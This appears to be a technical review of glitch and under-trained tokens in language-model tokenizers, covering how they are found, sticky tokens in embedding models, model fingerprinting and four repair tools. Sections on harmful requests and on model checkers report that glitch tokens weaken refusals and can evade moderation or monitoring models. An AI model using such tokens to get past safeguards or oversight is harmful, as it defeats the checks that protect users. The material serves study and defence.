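Claude 4, which has a different tokenizer, answered correctly every time, so the phrases are not hard to translate, and the errors most likely come from how OpenAI's models learned these tokens. All five models always recognised 铁血网, the name of a nationalist website about the military, and none ever translated 彩娱乐彩票, a lottery phrase. Finke did not test ordinary Chinese tokens from o200k for comparison, but GPT-4o, which also uses o200k, correctly repeated 96% of normal tokens in the study by Zhang, Wang and colleagues.

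Failures in the open model, gpt-oss-120b, only roughly predict those in the closed model, GPT-5. GPT-5 also failed every time on 15 of the 26 tokens that gpt-oss-120b never got right, compared with about 10 expected if the two models' failures were unrelated. It always answered correctly for another 5 of the 26. OpenAI may have trained the two models on different text, and GPT-5 is also more capable.

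Finke also concluded that the correct translations are good evidence that GPT-5 had seen some phrases from adult websites, because a model can translate a token that it reads as one unit only if it learned the meaning in training. The models did better on phrases with more search results on GitHub, a site for sharing code (rank correlation 0.448). Some of the phrases appear there in spam and in lists of words to block. GitHub is therefore a possible source, but the phrases that are common there may simply be common everywhere.

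The weak entries in o200k include English text as well as Chinese. One is "CHANTABILITY", the end of "MERCHANTABILITY", a word that appears in capitals in software licences. GPT-4o spelled the entry as "Chanceability".

### Identifying a model by its tokenizer

If a model fails on strings from a particular vocabulary, it probably uses that vocabulary, which can help to show where an undocumented model came from. Land and Bartolo tested two commercial Mistral models this way. Someone had leaked an early version of one of them, "medium", as "miqu", and it appeared to derive from Meta's Llama 2 70B. The commercial version of "medium" could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, such as "Mediabestanden" (Dutch for "media files").

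Mistral's "large" model failed on different strings, which also cause trouble in the company's open models. It also sometimes replied with control tokens, including one that marks a call to an external tool. Mistral later released a model whose tokenizer contains these tokens, which confirmed that they were real.

Shared failures show that two models use the same vocabulary, but not that they share weights. GPT-J and Phi-2 fail on the same strings from GPT-2's vocabulary, even though their developers trained them separately. A model trained from scratch with Llama 2's vocabulary would probably also fail on some of the same strings as Llama 2. For "medium", the leak is stronger evidence than the failed strings that Mistral started from Llama 2's weights.

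*UTF* (2024) proposes using under-trained tokens as a deliberate fingerprint. A model's owner finds such tokens with a version of Land and Bartolo's method, then briefly trains the model to answer a sequence of them with a fixed text. A suspect model that gives the same answer is probably a copy.

A fingerprinted model may give its secret answer to the wrong prompt. *UTF* tested an earlier fingerprinting method on Llama-2-7B-chat by sending random guesses, and the model withheld the answer in only 34.4% of cases. Under-trained tokens are useful for fingerprinting because ordinary users rarely type them and the model has little learned behavior for them that fingerprint training could disrupt.

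*TokenPrint* (2026) also tries to establish which models descend from which, but it removes glitch tokens first. It gives 32 models the same prompts and records which tokens each model ranks highest in its final output and at four earlier layers. It discards tokens whose output embeddings are more than five times the median length or less than a fifth of it. It then compares the remaining tokens as text rather than as token IDs, so it can compare models with different vocabularies.

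The filter makes sense for this purpose because a very long output embedding can give a token a high score regardless of the prompt. Two unrelated models that share a vocabulary may share such tokens, which would make the models look more closely related than they are.

### Sticky tokens in text-embedding models

Defects can also pass from language models to text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. Search engines compare these vectors to estimate how closely two texts are related. Many embedding models start from an existing language model and keep its vocabulary.

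In 2024, participants in a contest on the data science site Kaggle noticed that adding the Romanian word "lucrarea" ("the work") to a sentence could make it look more similar to an unrelated one. They were using Sentence-T5, an embedding model based on Google's T5. Chen, Wang and colleagues studied the effect in *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) and called such strings sticky tokens.

A sticky token pulls the similarity of any two sentences towards a fixed value *u*, the average similarity between the model's own token embeddings. Let *s₁* and *s₂* be two sentences and *I*(*s₂*, *t*, *n*) the second sentence after someone has inserted the token *t* into it *n* times. The token is sticky if, for all pairs of sentences and wherever the insertions go:

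|Sim(*s₁*, *I*(*s₂*, *t*, *n*)) − *u*| ≤ ε

ε is a small tolerance that the researchers set for each model. In the base version of Sentence-T5, *u* is about 0.8. Adding eight copies of "lucrarea" would therefore move the similarity of two unrelated sentences from 0.7 to nearly 0.8, while adding eight copies of "and" would change it little.

Because testing every token on every pair would take too long, Chen and colleagues first scored each token on five pairs of sentences. They kept the 2% that raised the similarity most consistently and checked these on all the pairs that started below *u*. They found 868 sticky tokens in 40 models. Sticky tokens made up at most about 0.1% of any model's vocabulary.

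Models in the same family often share sticky tokens, which they may inherit with a reused vocabulary. Eleven of the models, for example, use T5's vocabulary of 32,100 entries. T5's end-of-text marker is sticky in all eleven, and one of its numbered placeholders, which replace hidden words during T5's training, is sticky in eight.

Whether other tokens are sticky seems to depend on a model's size. "lucrarea" is among the examples for the base versions of Sentence-T5, GTR and Instructor, and "consacré" (French for "devoted") is among those for the largest versions of Sentence-T5 and GTR. If the vocabulary alone caused the defect, the same words should be sticky at every size. A likely explanation is that models of the same size started from the same T5 weights. However, the examples are hand-picked, so a word missing from a model's list may still be sticky in that model.

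Further training can considerably change the number of sticky tokens. Four embedding models based on Mistral 7B have 2, 17, 31 and 46. Two Alibaba models share Qwen2's vocabulary, but the one with 1.5 billion parameters has 5 sticky tokens and the one with 7 billion has 103.

Scarce training is at most part of the cause. Of the 868 sticky tokens, 7% are special tokens and 22% contain characters from outside the English alphabet. Most of the others are English words and word pieces, and the list for one model includes "human", "carpet" and "heating", which any large training text would contain. Chen and colleagues found that Sentence-T5 gives the sticky tokens they tested unusually high attention weights, and that the difference from normal tokens grows in the later layers. This describes how a token comes to dominate the final vector, but it doesn't explain why "carpet" does so and "and"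 does not.

To measure the harm, they inserted sticky or ordinary tokens into the texts of standard tests. Higher scores are better.

| Model and test | Original | With ordinary tokens | With sticky tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5 base, search for scientific papers | 45.76 | 44.58 | 26.76 |
| Sentence-T5 base, search for medical texts | 28.64 | 28.48 | 13.65 |
| Instructor base, search for scientific papers | 57.88 | 57.70 | 43.47 |
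| Instructor base, grouping biology papers | 26.40 | 18.05 | 26.05 |
| UAE-Large, search for scientific papers | 73.91 | 74.51 | 72.63 |

Sticky tokens cut Sentence-T5's medical search score by more than half, while ordinary tokens barely changed it. Neither had much effect on UAE-Large, which uses BERT's vocabulary. In one test, ordinary tokens did more damage than sticky ones. Across the tests, sticky tokens lowered scores by an average of 2.23 points more than ordinary tokens did (p = 0.017). That average is modest, but it includes a few very large losses. A text would rarely contain the same odd token eight times by accident, so the large losses matter mainly where someone can plant text in a search index.

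## What these tokens do in deployed systems

Users of deployed models seldom ask them to repeat a string or count its letters, so the number of tokens that fail such tests is a poor measure of harm. A glitch token matters when a task depends on the string it stands for, such as a product name, a database field or a variable in a program. There is good evidence that models make ordinary mistakes in these cases. The evidence that glitch tokens make models less safe is weaker, and nobody appears to have documented serious damage outside a test.

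### Wrong answers, faulty copies and broken code

In the "fortawesome" example from Tang and colleagues, one missing space leads the model to describe a library of icons as a game about building forts. Such mistakes can be hard to notice because, unlike the insults and garbled text of 2023, the answer sounds sensible, and a user who didn't know the library would have no reason to doubt it.

One study shows how common errors caused by glitch tokens are by running practical tasks with 2,000 glitch tokens for each of five models. It then repeats the tasks after replacing each glitch token with ordinary tokens that spell the same string.

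| Task | Counted as correct if | Correct before repair | Correct after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about a named thing | another model judges the answer relevant to it | 43.7% | 69.3% |
| Copy a sentence of 15 to 25 tokens | the copy matches, apart from spacing | 39.5% | 65.7% |
| Complete a function that uses the string as a name | the code uses the name correctly | 52.6% | 68.3% |
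| Average | | 45.2% | 67.8% |

Before repair, an average of 70.7% of the tokens caused at least one failure, and the share ranged from 67.4% in Llama 3.1 70B to 74.6% in the smaller of the two Gemma 4 models. If failures on the three tasks were unrelated, about 91% of the tokens would have caused at least one, so the same tokens tend to fail on more than one task.

Models can also fail these tasks with ordinary tokens, because one wrong character spoils a copied sentence and a model may not know an obscure product. A fair baseline for the 70.7% failure rate would use normal tokens of similar length and type, such as code fragments for code fragments, in the same prompts. Tang and colleagues did not run this comparison. If the models failed at least one task for 40% of these normal tokens, only about 31 of the 70.7 percentage points would be due to the glitch tokens.

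The results after repair are the closest substitute, since the text stays the same and only the tokens change. Average accuracy rose by 22.6 points, which is a better estimate of the harm done by the vocabulary entries than the original error rate of 54.8%. The repair covered only 78% to 90% of the tokens, depending on the model. If accuracy on the unrepaired tokens stayed at 45.2%, accuracy on the repaired ones was about 72%, so the models still failed more than a quarter of the tasks with ordinary tokens. Many of these strings are probably difficult for other reasons.

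Glitch tokens mostly impair a model's handling of the glitch string itself and have little effect on how it handles the surrounding text. In another test, Tang and colleagues put glitch tokens into sentences and asked three models questions that depended only on the other words. The models answered 89.4% correctly, and repairing the tokens changed this by 0.1 percentage points. Repair did make the 32 tokens after a glitch token slightly easier to predict, lowering their loss by an average of 3.8% across ten models.

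A glitch token in a question usually doesn't change whether the model answers correctly. Tang and colleagues gave ten models 3,164 questions each from four standard benchmarks, and 1.9% of these contained a glitch token for the model being tested. The share was 7.6% in a programming benchmark and 0.6% in a school mathematics benchmark. The repair altered the input in 489 cases and changed the outcome in seven, correcting five wrong answers and making two right answers wrong, for a net gain of three correct answers in 31,640.

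### Improbable bigrams

Two tokens that each work well alone can also fail as a pair. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, studied tokens that contain only part of a character. Land and Bartolo's prompt test leaves these out.

One of their examples is "ट能", a letter of the Devanagari script (used for Hindi) followed by a Chinese character. Each character takes three bytes. The tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 splits the string into two tokens, the first containing two bytes of "ट" and the second containing the last byte of "ट" and all of "能". When Jang and colleagues asked what the string meant, the model replied that "�능" had no standard meaning. Software displays "�" when it can't decode a byte, and "능" is the Korean reading of "能". When they split the text so that each character stayed whole, the model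 recognised "ट" as a Devanagari consonant.

Jang and colleagues suggest that incomplete tokens depend too much on their neighbours. The two bytes at the start of "ट" can begin 64 different characters, and only the next token shows which one it is. In training, that next token nearly always continues in the same script, so the model has little practice with anything else. To test this, they built pairs that the model had probably never seen together:

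1. Rank the vocabulary by how well trained each token looks, using Land and Bartolo's scores, and discard the lower half.
2. Pair tokens that end in an unfinished character with tokens that begin with the missing bytes.
3. Keep the pairs that decode to valid text and encode back to the same two tokens.
4. From these, choose pairs that mix two scripts.

They tested up to 100 pairs per model with four prompts. One asked the model to repeat the string, two asked what it meant, and one placed it in a Python list of usernames. A pair counted as a failure only if the model never reproduced the string correctly. For comparison, they built pairs of complete tokens with almost the same training ranks. They also reran the original strings with every character kept whole.

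| Model | Incomplete tokens | Complete tokens | Same strings, characters kept whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The last column is the stronger control, because the text is identical and only the split differs. The failures almost disappear in Llama and Mistral-Nemo, so the incomplete tokens must cause most of them. Half of the strings still fail in LG's EXAONE, which suggests that the odd mixture of scripts is itself a problem for that model.

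Command R did slightly worse with whole characters. Of its 100 strings, 81 combined Hebrew and Korean, so Jang and colleagues tested Llama on 38 such pairs. Keeping the characters whole reduced Llama's failures from 32 to 20, so the combination of scripts doesn't explain Command R's result.

These rates do not measure how often users meet the problem, because the pairs were unlikely by design and people rarely write a Hindi letter directly against a Chinese character. The experiment shows that testing a vocabulary one token at a time, as nearly all the detection tools do, can miss defects. Llama 3.1's vocabulary has 1,224 incomplete tokens, which form about 71,000 valid pairs, and Command R's has nearly 1.5 million such pairs.

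Jang and colleagues suggest that a model could corrupt data if it can't reproduce a value, and that someone could choose a username that an automated moderator can't repeat. They did not test either case.

Incomplete tokens can also cause trouble when a model outputs them. *Byte-level Tokenizers Unavoidably Enable LLMs to Generate Ill-formed UTF-8* proves that a byte-level tokenizer with fewer entries than Unicode has characters must either lack some characters or allow invalid byte sequences. Software that expects valid text can crash on these sequences. Converting a model's output to text piece by piece, as a chat window does, can also give a different result from converting it all at once, because a token may end in the middle of a character.

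### Harmful requests

Tang and colleagues also tested whether glitch tokens weaken a model's refusals. They gave three models 1,000 harmful requests each, all containing a glitch token, and had another model judge the answers. On average, 23.4% of the answers were unsafe before repair and 6.1% afterwards.

| Model | Unsafe before repair | Unsafe after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 30.9% | 9.2% |
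| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.1% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.3% | 4.1% |

The paper does not report how often the models answered the same requests unsafely without glitch tokens, so the 23.4% includes an unknown number of failures that would have happened anyway. The drop of 17.3 points is more informative because repair changes the tokens but not the text. About half of the remaining 6.1% could come from glitch tokens that the method could not repair. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled answers, so its error rate is about as large as the unsafe-answer rates after repair.

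The size of the effect depends heavily on the test. In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, Tang and colleagues reported an average unsafe rate of 96.36% before a different repair and 2.87% after it. The 96.36% and 23.4% figures both come from deliberate attempts to make models misbehave, so they don't estimate what happens in everyday use.

The same paper reports that the effect carries over to models with other tokenizers and to commercial moderation systems. Under-training is unlikely to explain this transfer, because a string that is one token in one vocabulary usually splits into several ordinary tokens in another. Strange text may weaken refusals by itself, and a poorly trained token may add to the effect. Tang and colleagues informed nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, of their findings.

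### How often ordinary text contains them

Under a broad definition, glitch tokens are common in chat data. Li and colleagues counted them in three datasets totaling over 700 million tokens. Averaged over seven models, they made up 3.4% of the tokens in Alpaca-52k and 2.1% and 2.2% in two collections of shared conversations. At 2%, a 200-token answer would contain about four. If each caused a visible error, chat models would be almost unusable, so most of these tokens must work well enough in normal sentences.

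The strings that cause the most dramatic failures are much rarer, and many of those on the 2023 list never occur in OpenWebText. A 2024 LessWrong post, *glitch token catalog almost a full clear*, reports 156 occurrences of "cffff" there, mostly in World of Warcraft chat logs, where it is part of a code for coloured text, and none of the longer "cffffcc". The most common printable token in the catalog was ".[", probably because footnote markers often follow a full stop. It occurred 20,604 times in about 9 billion tokens, or roughly two per million.

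The risk also depends on the user's language and work. Liu and colleagues found near-zero tokens in Telugu text but none in their English samples. Programmers probably encounter weak tokens more often than most users, since many of these tokens are fragments of code.

### Reported incidents

The clearest failure in a public product is still from early 2023, when ChatGPT treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute". Users got wrong words, and no one seems to have reported losing money or data. Of the newer reports, the one on GPT-5 describes a deliberate test, and those on GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 don't establish that a vocabulary entry was the cause.

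Some incidents may have gone unrecognised. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) calls under-trained tokens "silent failures" and notes that developers seldom identify them. A company that finds a wrong product description in its database would probably assume the model made it up. To trace the error to a token, the company would need the exact input text, including spaces, and to check how the tokenizer split it. The lack of documented incidents is therefore weak evidence that glitch tokens cause no harm, but it suggests that large and obvious damage is rare.

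### Wasted vocabulary space

Under-trained tokens make a model less efficient even if nobody ever types them. Land and Bartolo point out that they take up places in a fixed-size vocabulary that more common strings could use. With those strings in the vocabulary, texts would split into fewer tokens, and models would need less computation to process and generate them.

Unused vocabulary entries take up little memory in large models. The roughly 936 unused rows in gpt-oss have 2,880 parameters each in both the input and output tables, about 5.4 million in total. That is about 0.03% of the smaller gpt-oss model, which has roughly 20 billion parameters. The share can be larger in very small models. In the smallest Pythia, the two tables hold over 73% of the parameters, so a vocabulary with 1% unused entries would waste about 0.7% of the model.

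The lost compression is probably small too, because the strings that would fill the free slots are also rare. A new entry saves one token each time BPE uses it to join a pair. In Jain and colleagues' vocabulary of 200,000, more than half of the entries occurred fewer than 256 times in the sample, so each additional entry would save at most about 256 tokens across it. Chizhov and colleagues' deletion test supports this, since removing 2,000 entries from a vocabulary of 32,768 did not make encoded code longer.

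### When one model checks another

Developers often use one language model to grade or monitor another. This works best if the two models make different mistakes, and a shared vocabulary makes that less likely. Suppose a model reads a customer's username as "distribute" and writes that word in a record. A second model that checks the record against the original message may approve it if it also reads the username as something like "distribute". Claude 2.1 made a similar error when it described different strings in a list as identical.

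Li and colleagues' overlap figures imply that GPT-4 mishandles about four in five of the tokens that GPT-3.5 does, which gives a rough idea of how often a model and its checker might share weak tokens. No one has tested how many mistakes a checking model misses because of this overlap. A checker with the same weak token might still notice the error, because different models tend to substitute different words.

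Developers can catch copying errors with an ordinary program that compares the two strings byte by byte. Mistakes about meaning, as with "fortawesome", need a checker that understands the name, preferably a model with a different vocabulary, which will probably receive the name as several ordinary tokens. Such a model is not a complete safeguard against harmful requests, because Tang and colleagues report that the effect also reaches moderation systems and models with other tokenizers.

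## Repairing glitch tokens and preventing new ones

The obvious way to repair a glitch token in a finished model is to train the model a little more on the missing string, but in two studies this made models worse at other tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat on 3,000 questions that ask it to repeat a token, each paired with the right answer. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 45.3% to 22.9%, and the share of problems it solved on the first attempt in a programming test fell from 12.9% to 0.9%. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) reports milder losses in five models, whose average score in school mathematics fell from 31.4% to 25.5%. Copying exercises change weights that the model also uses for other tasks. Neither group describes mixing ordinary text into the exercises, which might have limited the damage.

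Four published tools instead leave most or all of the original weights unchanged, and all four first need a list of the model's glitch tokens.

### GlitchProber: correcting activations

GlitchProber, which Zhang and colleagues built to detect glitch tokens, can also repair them by changing numbers inside the network while it runs. It works on each layer's MLP, which has thousands of neurons. Each neuron produces one number, its activation. GlitchProber records these for a random sample of normal tokens and picks out two groups of neurons:

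- "on" neurons, whose activation is above 1 for more than 99% of the sampled tokens
- "off" neurons, whose activation never rises above 1

When the model reads a glitch token, the tool adds β to every "on" neuron and divides every "off" neuron by α. With β = 1.5 and α = 4, an "on" neuron at 0.4 rises to 1.9, and an "off" neuron at 6 drops to 1.5. The rest of the network then continues from the corrected values.

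Using these two values for every model repaired 36.8% of the glitch tokens on average. Calculating β and α separately for each model, from the gaps between its normal and glitch activations, raised the average to 50.1%. The repair rate ranged from 37.6% in Mistral 7B to 62.6% in Llama 2. The tool changes only layers 19 to 28 of Llama 2's 32 layers because corrections very close to the output made the repair less effective.

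The repair can lower a model's benchmark scores and slow it down. In Zhang and colleagues' own test, the MMLU score fell from 45.3% to 41.7%. Fan and colleagues found that Yi-6B's score in school mathematics fell from 40.7% to 11.2%. They also measured a drop in speed from 66.3 to 11.8 tokens per second, using what they call a simple implementation. Tang and colleagues later measured only about 9% more response time, so most of the slowdown probably came from the implementation, not the method.

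### GlitchEdit: rewriting embeddings

GlitchEdit, from Tang and colleagues, changes the embeddings of the listed tokens once, before anyone uses the model. It needs no training and doesn't slow the model down. In the configuration the group later used for comparisons, it mixes each token's embedding with those of one to ten nearby normal tokens. It tries proportions in steps of 0.1 and keeps a mixture only if the model then behaves correctly.

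If α is the neighbours' share and *n* is their average, the new embedding is:

e′ = (1 − α)e + αn

For the unseen string "xqzv" from the earlier example, *e* is (0.003, 0.004). With *n* = (0.5, 0.2) and α = 0.6, the new embedding is (0.301, 0.122), which is about 65 times as long as *e*.

The edit gives the model a clear signal where it had almost none, but the signal carries information about other strings. Mixing the embeddings of "cat" and "hat" does not teach a model how to spell a third word. The method should therefore work best for tokens with a close variant in the vocabulary, such as the same string without its leading space, though nobody appears to have tested this. In models with tied embeddings, the edit also changes the token's score as a possible next token.

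### GlitchCleaner: a gated adapter

Fan and colleagues add a small trainable part to the network and leave the original weights as they are. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin tables, *A* and *B*, to a large table of weights *W*:

W′ = W + λ(α/r)AB

The rank *r* is the width of the thin tables. Fan and colleagues set both *r* and the scaling factor α to 4, so α/r is 1. In Llama-2-7b-chat, they adapt two weight tables in each of ten layers. Each table is 4,096 by 11,008, so its adapter needs 4 × (4,096 + 11,008) = 60,416 parameters. The twenty adapters have about 1.2 million parameters in total, or 0.02% of the model's parameters.

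The gate λ is 1 if the prompt contains a listed glitch token and 0 otherwise. With the gate closed, the model is exactly the original, which is why Fan and colleagues call the method lossless. However, one listed token opens the gate for the whole prompt. Under the broad definition of Li and colleagues, about 2% of the tokens in chat data are glitch tokens. If they were spread evenly, only about 2% of 200-token prompts would contain none (0.98²⁰⁰ = 0.018). Gemma's benchmark scores changed after the repair, from 11.0% to 9.3% in mathematics and from 38.1% to 40.3% on MMLU, so the gate must have opened for some questions. The average scores over five models hardly moved, so the adapter seems to do little harm when the gate is open. Speed fell by only 5%.

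The adapter learns from prompts that ask the model to copy each listed token, paired with the correct answers. Fan and colleagues report an average repair rate of 86.9%, but they tested on the same tokens and prompt wording they had used for training. Their result shows that the adapter learned its training examples, but not that the model can now use the tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B they report 95.1%, whereas Tang and colleagues, who used other prompts and also tested spelling and length, measured 68.1%.

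### Why deleting a merge rule backfires

All three tools need access to the model's internals. Land and Bartolo suggested in 2024 that a service could instead clean known bad tokens out of its input. The simplest way to do this without altering the text is to delete the merge rule that creates the token, so the tokenizer stops one step earlier and produces two ordinary pieces.

But other tokens may depend on the same rule. In the earlier toy vocabulary, rule 2 joins "h" and "at" into "hat", and rule 4 joins "hat" and "s" into "hats". Deleting rule 2 to remove "hat" also removes "hats", which then comes out as h·at·s. Tang and colleagues found a real case in Qwen3.8-27B, where "rastructure" is a glitch token but the tokenizer also needs it to build "Infrastructure", which the model handles well. After the deletion, "Infrastructure" reached the model in three pieces and failed the test.

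They deleted the rules for all known glitch tokens in two models and reran the three tasks (repetition, spelling and length) on the whole vocabulary. The counts below were calculated from their percentages.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens before | 22,026 (17.17%) | 29,451 (11.86%) |
| Repaired by the deletion | about 8,110 | about 12,000 |
| Normal tokens that now fail | about 10,340 | about 14,180 |
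| Glitch tokens afterwards | about 24,250 (18.91%) | about 31,640 (12.74%) |

The share of glitch tokens that improved was larger than the share of normal tokens that got worse (36.8% versus 9.7% in Llama). But Llama has almost five times as many normal tokens as glitch tokens, so the total number of failures rose.

Deleting the rules for the pieces too, and then for their own pieces, broke even more normal tokens. The best depth depended on the model. Two levels of splitting repaired the most tokens in Qwen (44.2%, against 40.7% with one level and 38.6% with three) but were the worst choice for Llama.

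### Can a model read text that is split differently?

The sequence of tokens that a tokenizer produces for a text is its canonical tokenization. Any other sequence that decodes to the same text is non-canonical, such as c·hat·s for "chats" in the toy vocabulary. A model is trained almost entirely on canonical sequences, so it is not obvious that it can handle the others. But it gets some practice from misspelled words, rare names and words broken across lines, which the tokenizer splits in unusual ways and the model has to connect with the normal forms.

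*Broken Tokens* (2025) tested this by giving models ordinary benchmark questions with the text split at random or into single characters. The table shows averages across the eleven multiple-choice benchmarks in the paper's results.

| Model | Normal split | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.1% | 75.3% | 72.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.7% | 67.2% | 60.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 74.1% | 52.4% | 43.5% |

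With a random split, Qwen lost less than 6 points but OLMo lost almost 22, so tolerance of random splits depends heavily on the model. Tang and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Ghosh and Jyothi which reports that this tolerance differs between languages, which matters because many glitch tokens are not English.

These experiments changed the whole text, whereas a repair has to change only the glitch token and can use the best split for it. Jang and colleagues' test on improbable bigrams is closer to such a repair, since splitting the same strings along character boundaries removed nearly all of the failures in Llama and Mistral-Nemo.

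### GlitchPatch: choosing a substitute for each token

GlitchPatch, the newest of the four tools, doesn't change the merge rules. After the tokenizer encodes the text as usual, GlitchPatch looks up each token number in a table and replaces the listed tokens. "Infrastructure" stays whole because its number isn't in the table, but GlitchPatch replaces a lone "rastructure" with pieces that spell the same string.

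Tang and colleagues build the table in advance by searching for a substitute for each glitch token:

1. Find the ways to write the token's bytes as a sequence of normal tokens, with at most eight extra tokens.
2. Rank these sequences with a cheap estimate and keep the best eight.
3. Put each sequence into three complete prompts, one for each task, and discard it if it fails any of them.
4. Run 12 other prompts with the original token and with each remaining sequence, and calculate a utility. Choose the sequence with the highest utility if it is above 0.05.
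5. Test the chosen sequence on four new prompts. Store it only if it passes all four, and otherwise keep the original token.

The search in step 1 can use any normal token in the vocabulary, including ones that the merge rules would never produce for this string. The estimate in step 2 uses *f*, the share of three short test prompts that a piece or a pair of adjacent pieces fails. For a sequence *v₁*, *v₂*, … with Δ extra tokens, it is:

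J = Σ f(vⱼ) + 0.5 Σ f(vⱼ₋₁, vⱼ) + 0.02Δ

A low *J* is good. The pair term matters because two pieces that each work alone can still fail together. When Tang and colleagues left that term out, they repaired 81.7% of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens instead of 87.5%.

The utility in step 4 weighs the failures that a sequence repairs against the successes it spoils:

U = N_fix/m − κ · N_reg/m₊ − λ · Δ/B

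*m* is the number of prompts (12), and *m₊* is the number that the original token passes. *N_fix* is the number of prompts that failed before and now pass, and *N_reg* is the number that passed before and now fail. The default settings are κ = 2, λ = 0.02 and *B* = 8.

As an invented example, suppose "hats" is a glitch token in the toy vocabulary and the other ten entries are normal. There are three ways to spell it, and the original token passes 5 of the 12 prompts.

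| Sequence | Estimate J | Three check prompts | Repaired | Spoiled | Passed in total | Utility U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hat·s | 0.353 | passes all | 6 | 1 | 10 of 12 | 0.098 |
| h·at·s | 0.373 | passes all | 4 | 0 | 9 of 12 | 0.328 |
| h·a·t·s | 0.560 | fails one | – | – | – | discarded |

For hat·s, both pieces work alone but the pair fails two of its three short prompts, so *J* = 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.353. All three sequences go on to the full tests because there is room for eight. The utilities of the two that survive are:

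hat·s: 6/12 − 2 × 1/5 − 0.02 × 1/8 = 0.0975

h·at·s: 4/12 − 2 × 0/5 − 0.02 × 2/8 = 0.328

GlitchPatch chooses h·at·s, although hat·s passes more prompts in total, because a repaired prompt adds 1/12 (0.083) to the score and a spoiled one subtracts 2/5 (0.4). If h·at·s also passes the four final prompts, the table gets a rule that replaces "hats" with "h", "at" and "s", which adds two tokens each time.

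Sequence length hardly affects the result, since each extra token lowers the score by only 0.0025. The 0.05 threshold is also lenient. A sequence that repairs one prompt and spoils none scores at least 0.083 − 0.02 = 0.063, so the threshold rejects only sequences that spoil a prompt or repair none.

GlitchPatch's repair rate depends less on the exact weights than on having many sequences to choose from. With κ at 1, 2 or 4, it repaired 87.2%, 87.5% and 86.7% of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens. The rate fell to 71.8% when Tang and colleagues fully tested only the best-ranked sequence instead of eight, and to 73.8% when they allowed only pieces from the token's own merge history. Always replacing a token with the two pieces it was merged from repaired 41.9%, about as many as deleting the merge rules did, but it didn't harm other tokens as deletion did.

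### The comparison on ten models

Tang and colleagues compared the four tools on ten models from six tokenizer families. A token counts as repaired if it fails at least one of the three tasks before the repair and passes all three afterwards. Preparation times are for eight A100 chips.

| Tool | Glitch tokens repaired (mean) | Lowest and highest | Normal tokens that now fail | Preparation | Extra response time |
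|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | 24.6% | 12.4%–36.2% | 382 | 2.2 hours | about 9% |
| GlitchEdit | 58.4% | 50.8%–66.4% | 182 | 4.3 hours | none |
| GlitchCleaner | 70.7% | 59.1%–81.3% | 713 | 10.4 hours | about 1% |
| GlitchPatch | 85.1% | 80.5%–91.0% | 0 | 0.9 hours | under 0.1% |

GlitchPatch had the highest repair rate in every model and cut the average share of the vocabulary that fails from 14.88% to 2.27%. Its value in the fourth column is zero by design, because prompts without a listed token reach the model unchanged. The last figure holds if one request in ten contains a listed token. Requests with one take 0.3% to 0.7% longer.

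Tang and colleagues, who developed GlitchPatch and GlitchEdit, ran this comparison, and some of their results for the rival tools are puzzling. GlitchProber repaired about half as many tokens as Zhang and colleagues had reported. The newer models or differences in the implementation might explain this, but the stricter definition doesn't, since GlitchProber's repair rate was 22.9% even for tokens that fail the repetition task. GlitchCleaner's 713 damaged tokens also don't fit its published design, in which the adapter stays off unless the prompt contains a listed token. Tang and colleagues write that the adapter may produce small activations on other tokens, so the version they tested may differ from the original.

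GlitchPatch also chooses its substitutes using the same three kinds of task as the final test, though with different wording. In practical tasks, such as answering questions about a named product, its average accuracy was still 9.9 points higher than that of GlitchCleaner, the second-best tool. The ranking is therefore probably right, but another group needs to confirm the size of the gaps.

In Qwen3.8-27B, 1,473 glitch tokens (5.0%) have no substitute because they are single bytes or other short units that no sequence of normal tokens can spell. For another 5.6%, the best substitute did too much damage, and 1.7% got a substitute that failed the final test. Tokens that can be split in many ways are easier to repair. The repair rate was 85.4% for tokens with one to three possible splits and 98.7% for those with more than 50.

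GlitchPatch covers only what the model reads, so it does nothing when the model fails to write a token that isn't in the prompt. The table is also specific to one checkpoint, so the developer has to rebuild it after any further training. Rebuilding took between 0.4 and 2.1 hours in these tests. Only someone who controls the token numbers can use GlitchPatch. A customer who sends text to a commercial model can at most change the text, for example by writing "fort awesome" with a space.

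### Preventing weak entries

Repairs leave the bad entries in the vocabulary. Developers who build a new tokenizer can avoid many of them, but only before training the model, because the vocabulary is hard to change afterwards.

The best evidence from large models supports building the tokenizer from the same text that later trains the model, as EleutherAI did for GPT-NeoX and Pythia. OLMo reused their vocabulary with different text and had over ten times as many under-trained tokens. The main drawback is delay, since developers would have to wait for the final, cleaned text or build the tokenizer again. They also couldn't reuse someone else's tokenizer.

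More training text may also help. Fan and colleagues counted 2,539 glitch tokens in version 0.1 of Mistral 7B's instruction model and 1,020 in version 0.3, and they attribute such declines to larger and broader training data. Mistral has not published its training data, so their explanation remains a guess.

If BPE counted each string only once per file, strings that one file repeats thousands of times would not get a vocabulary entry, as the variable name "Loremipum" did in StarCoder2. Chizhov and colleagues' tokenizers, which favour strings found in many code repositories, greatly reduced the number of under-trained tokens, but only in small models trained on code.

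The algorithm has to record which documents contain each pair, which takes more memory than a single total. A pure document count also can't rank the most common pairs, such as "t" followed by "h", because nearly every document contains them, so the algorithm still needs the ordinary count to separate them. The method also doesn't remove intermediate fragments such as " practition", which occurs in as many documents as the longer words that contain it.

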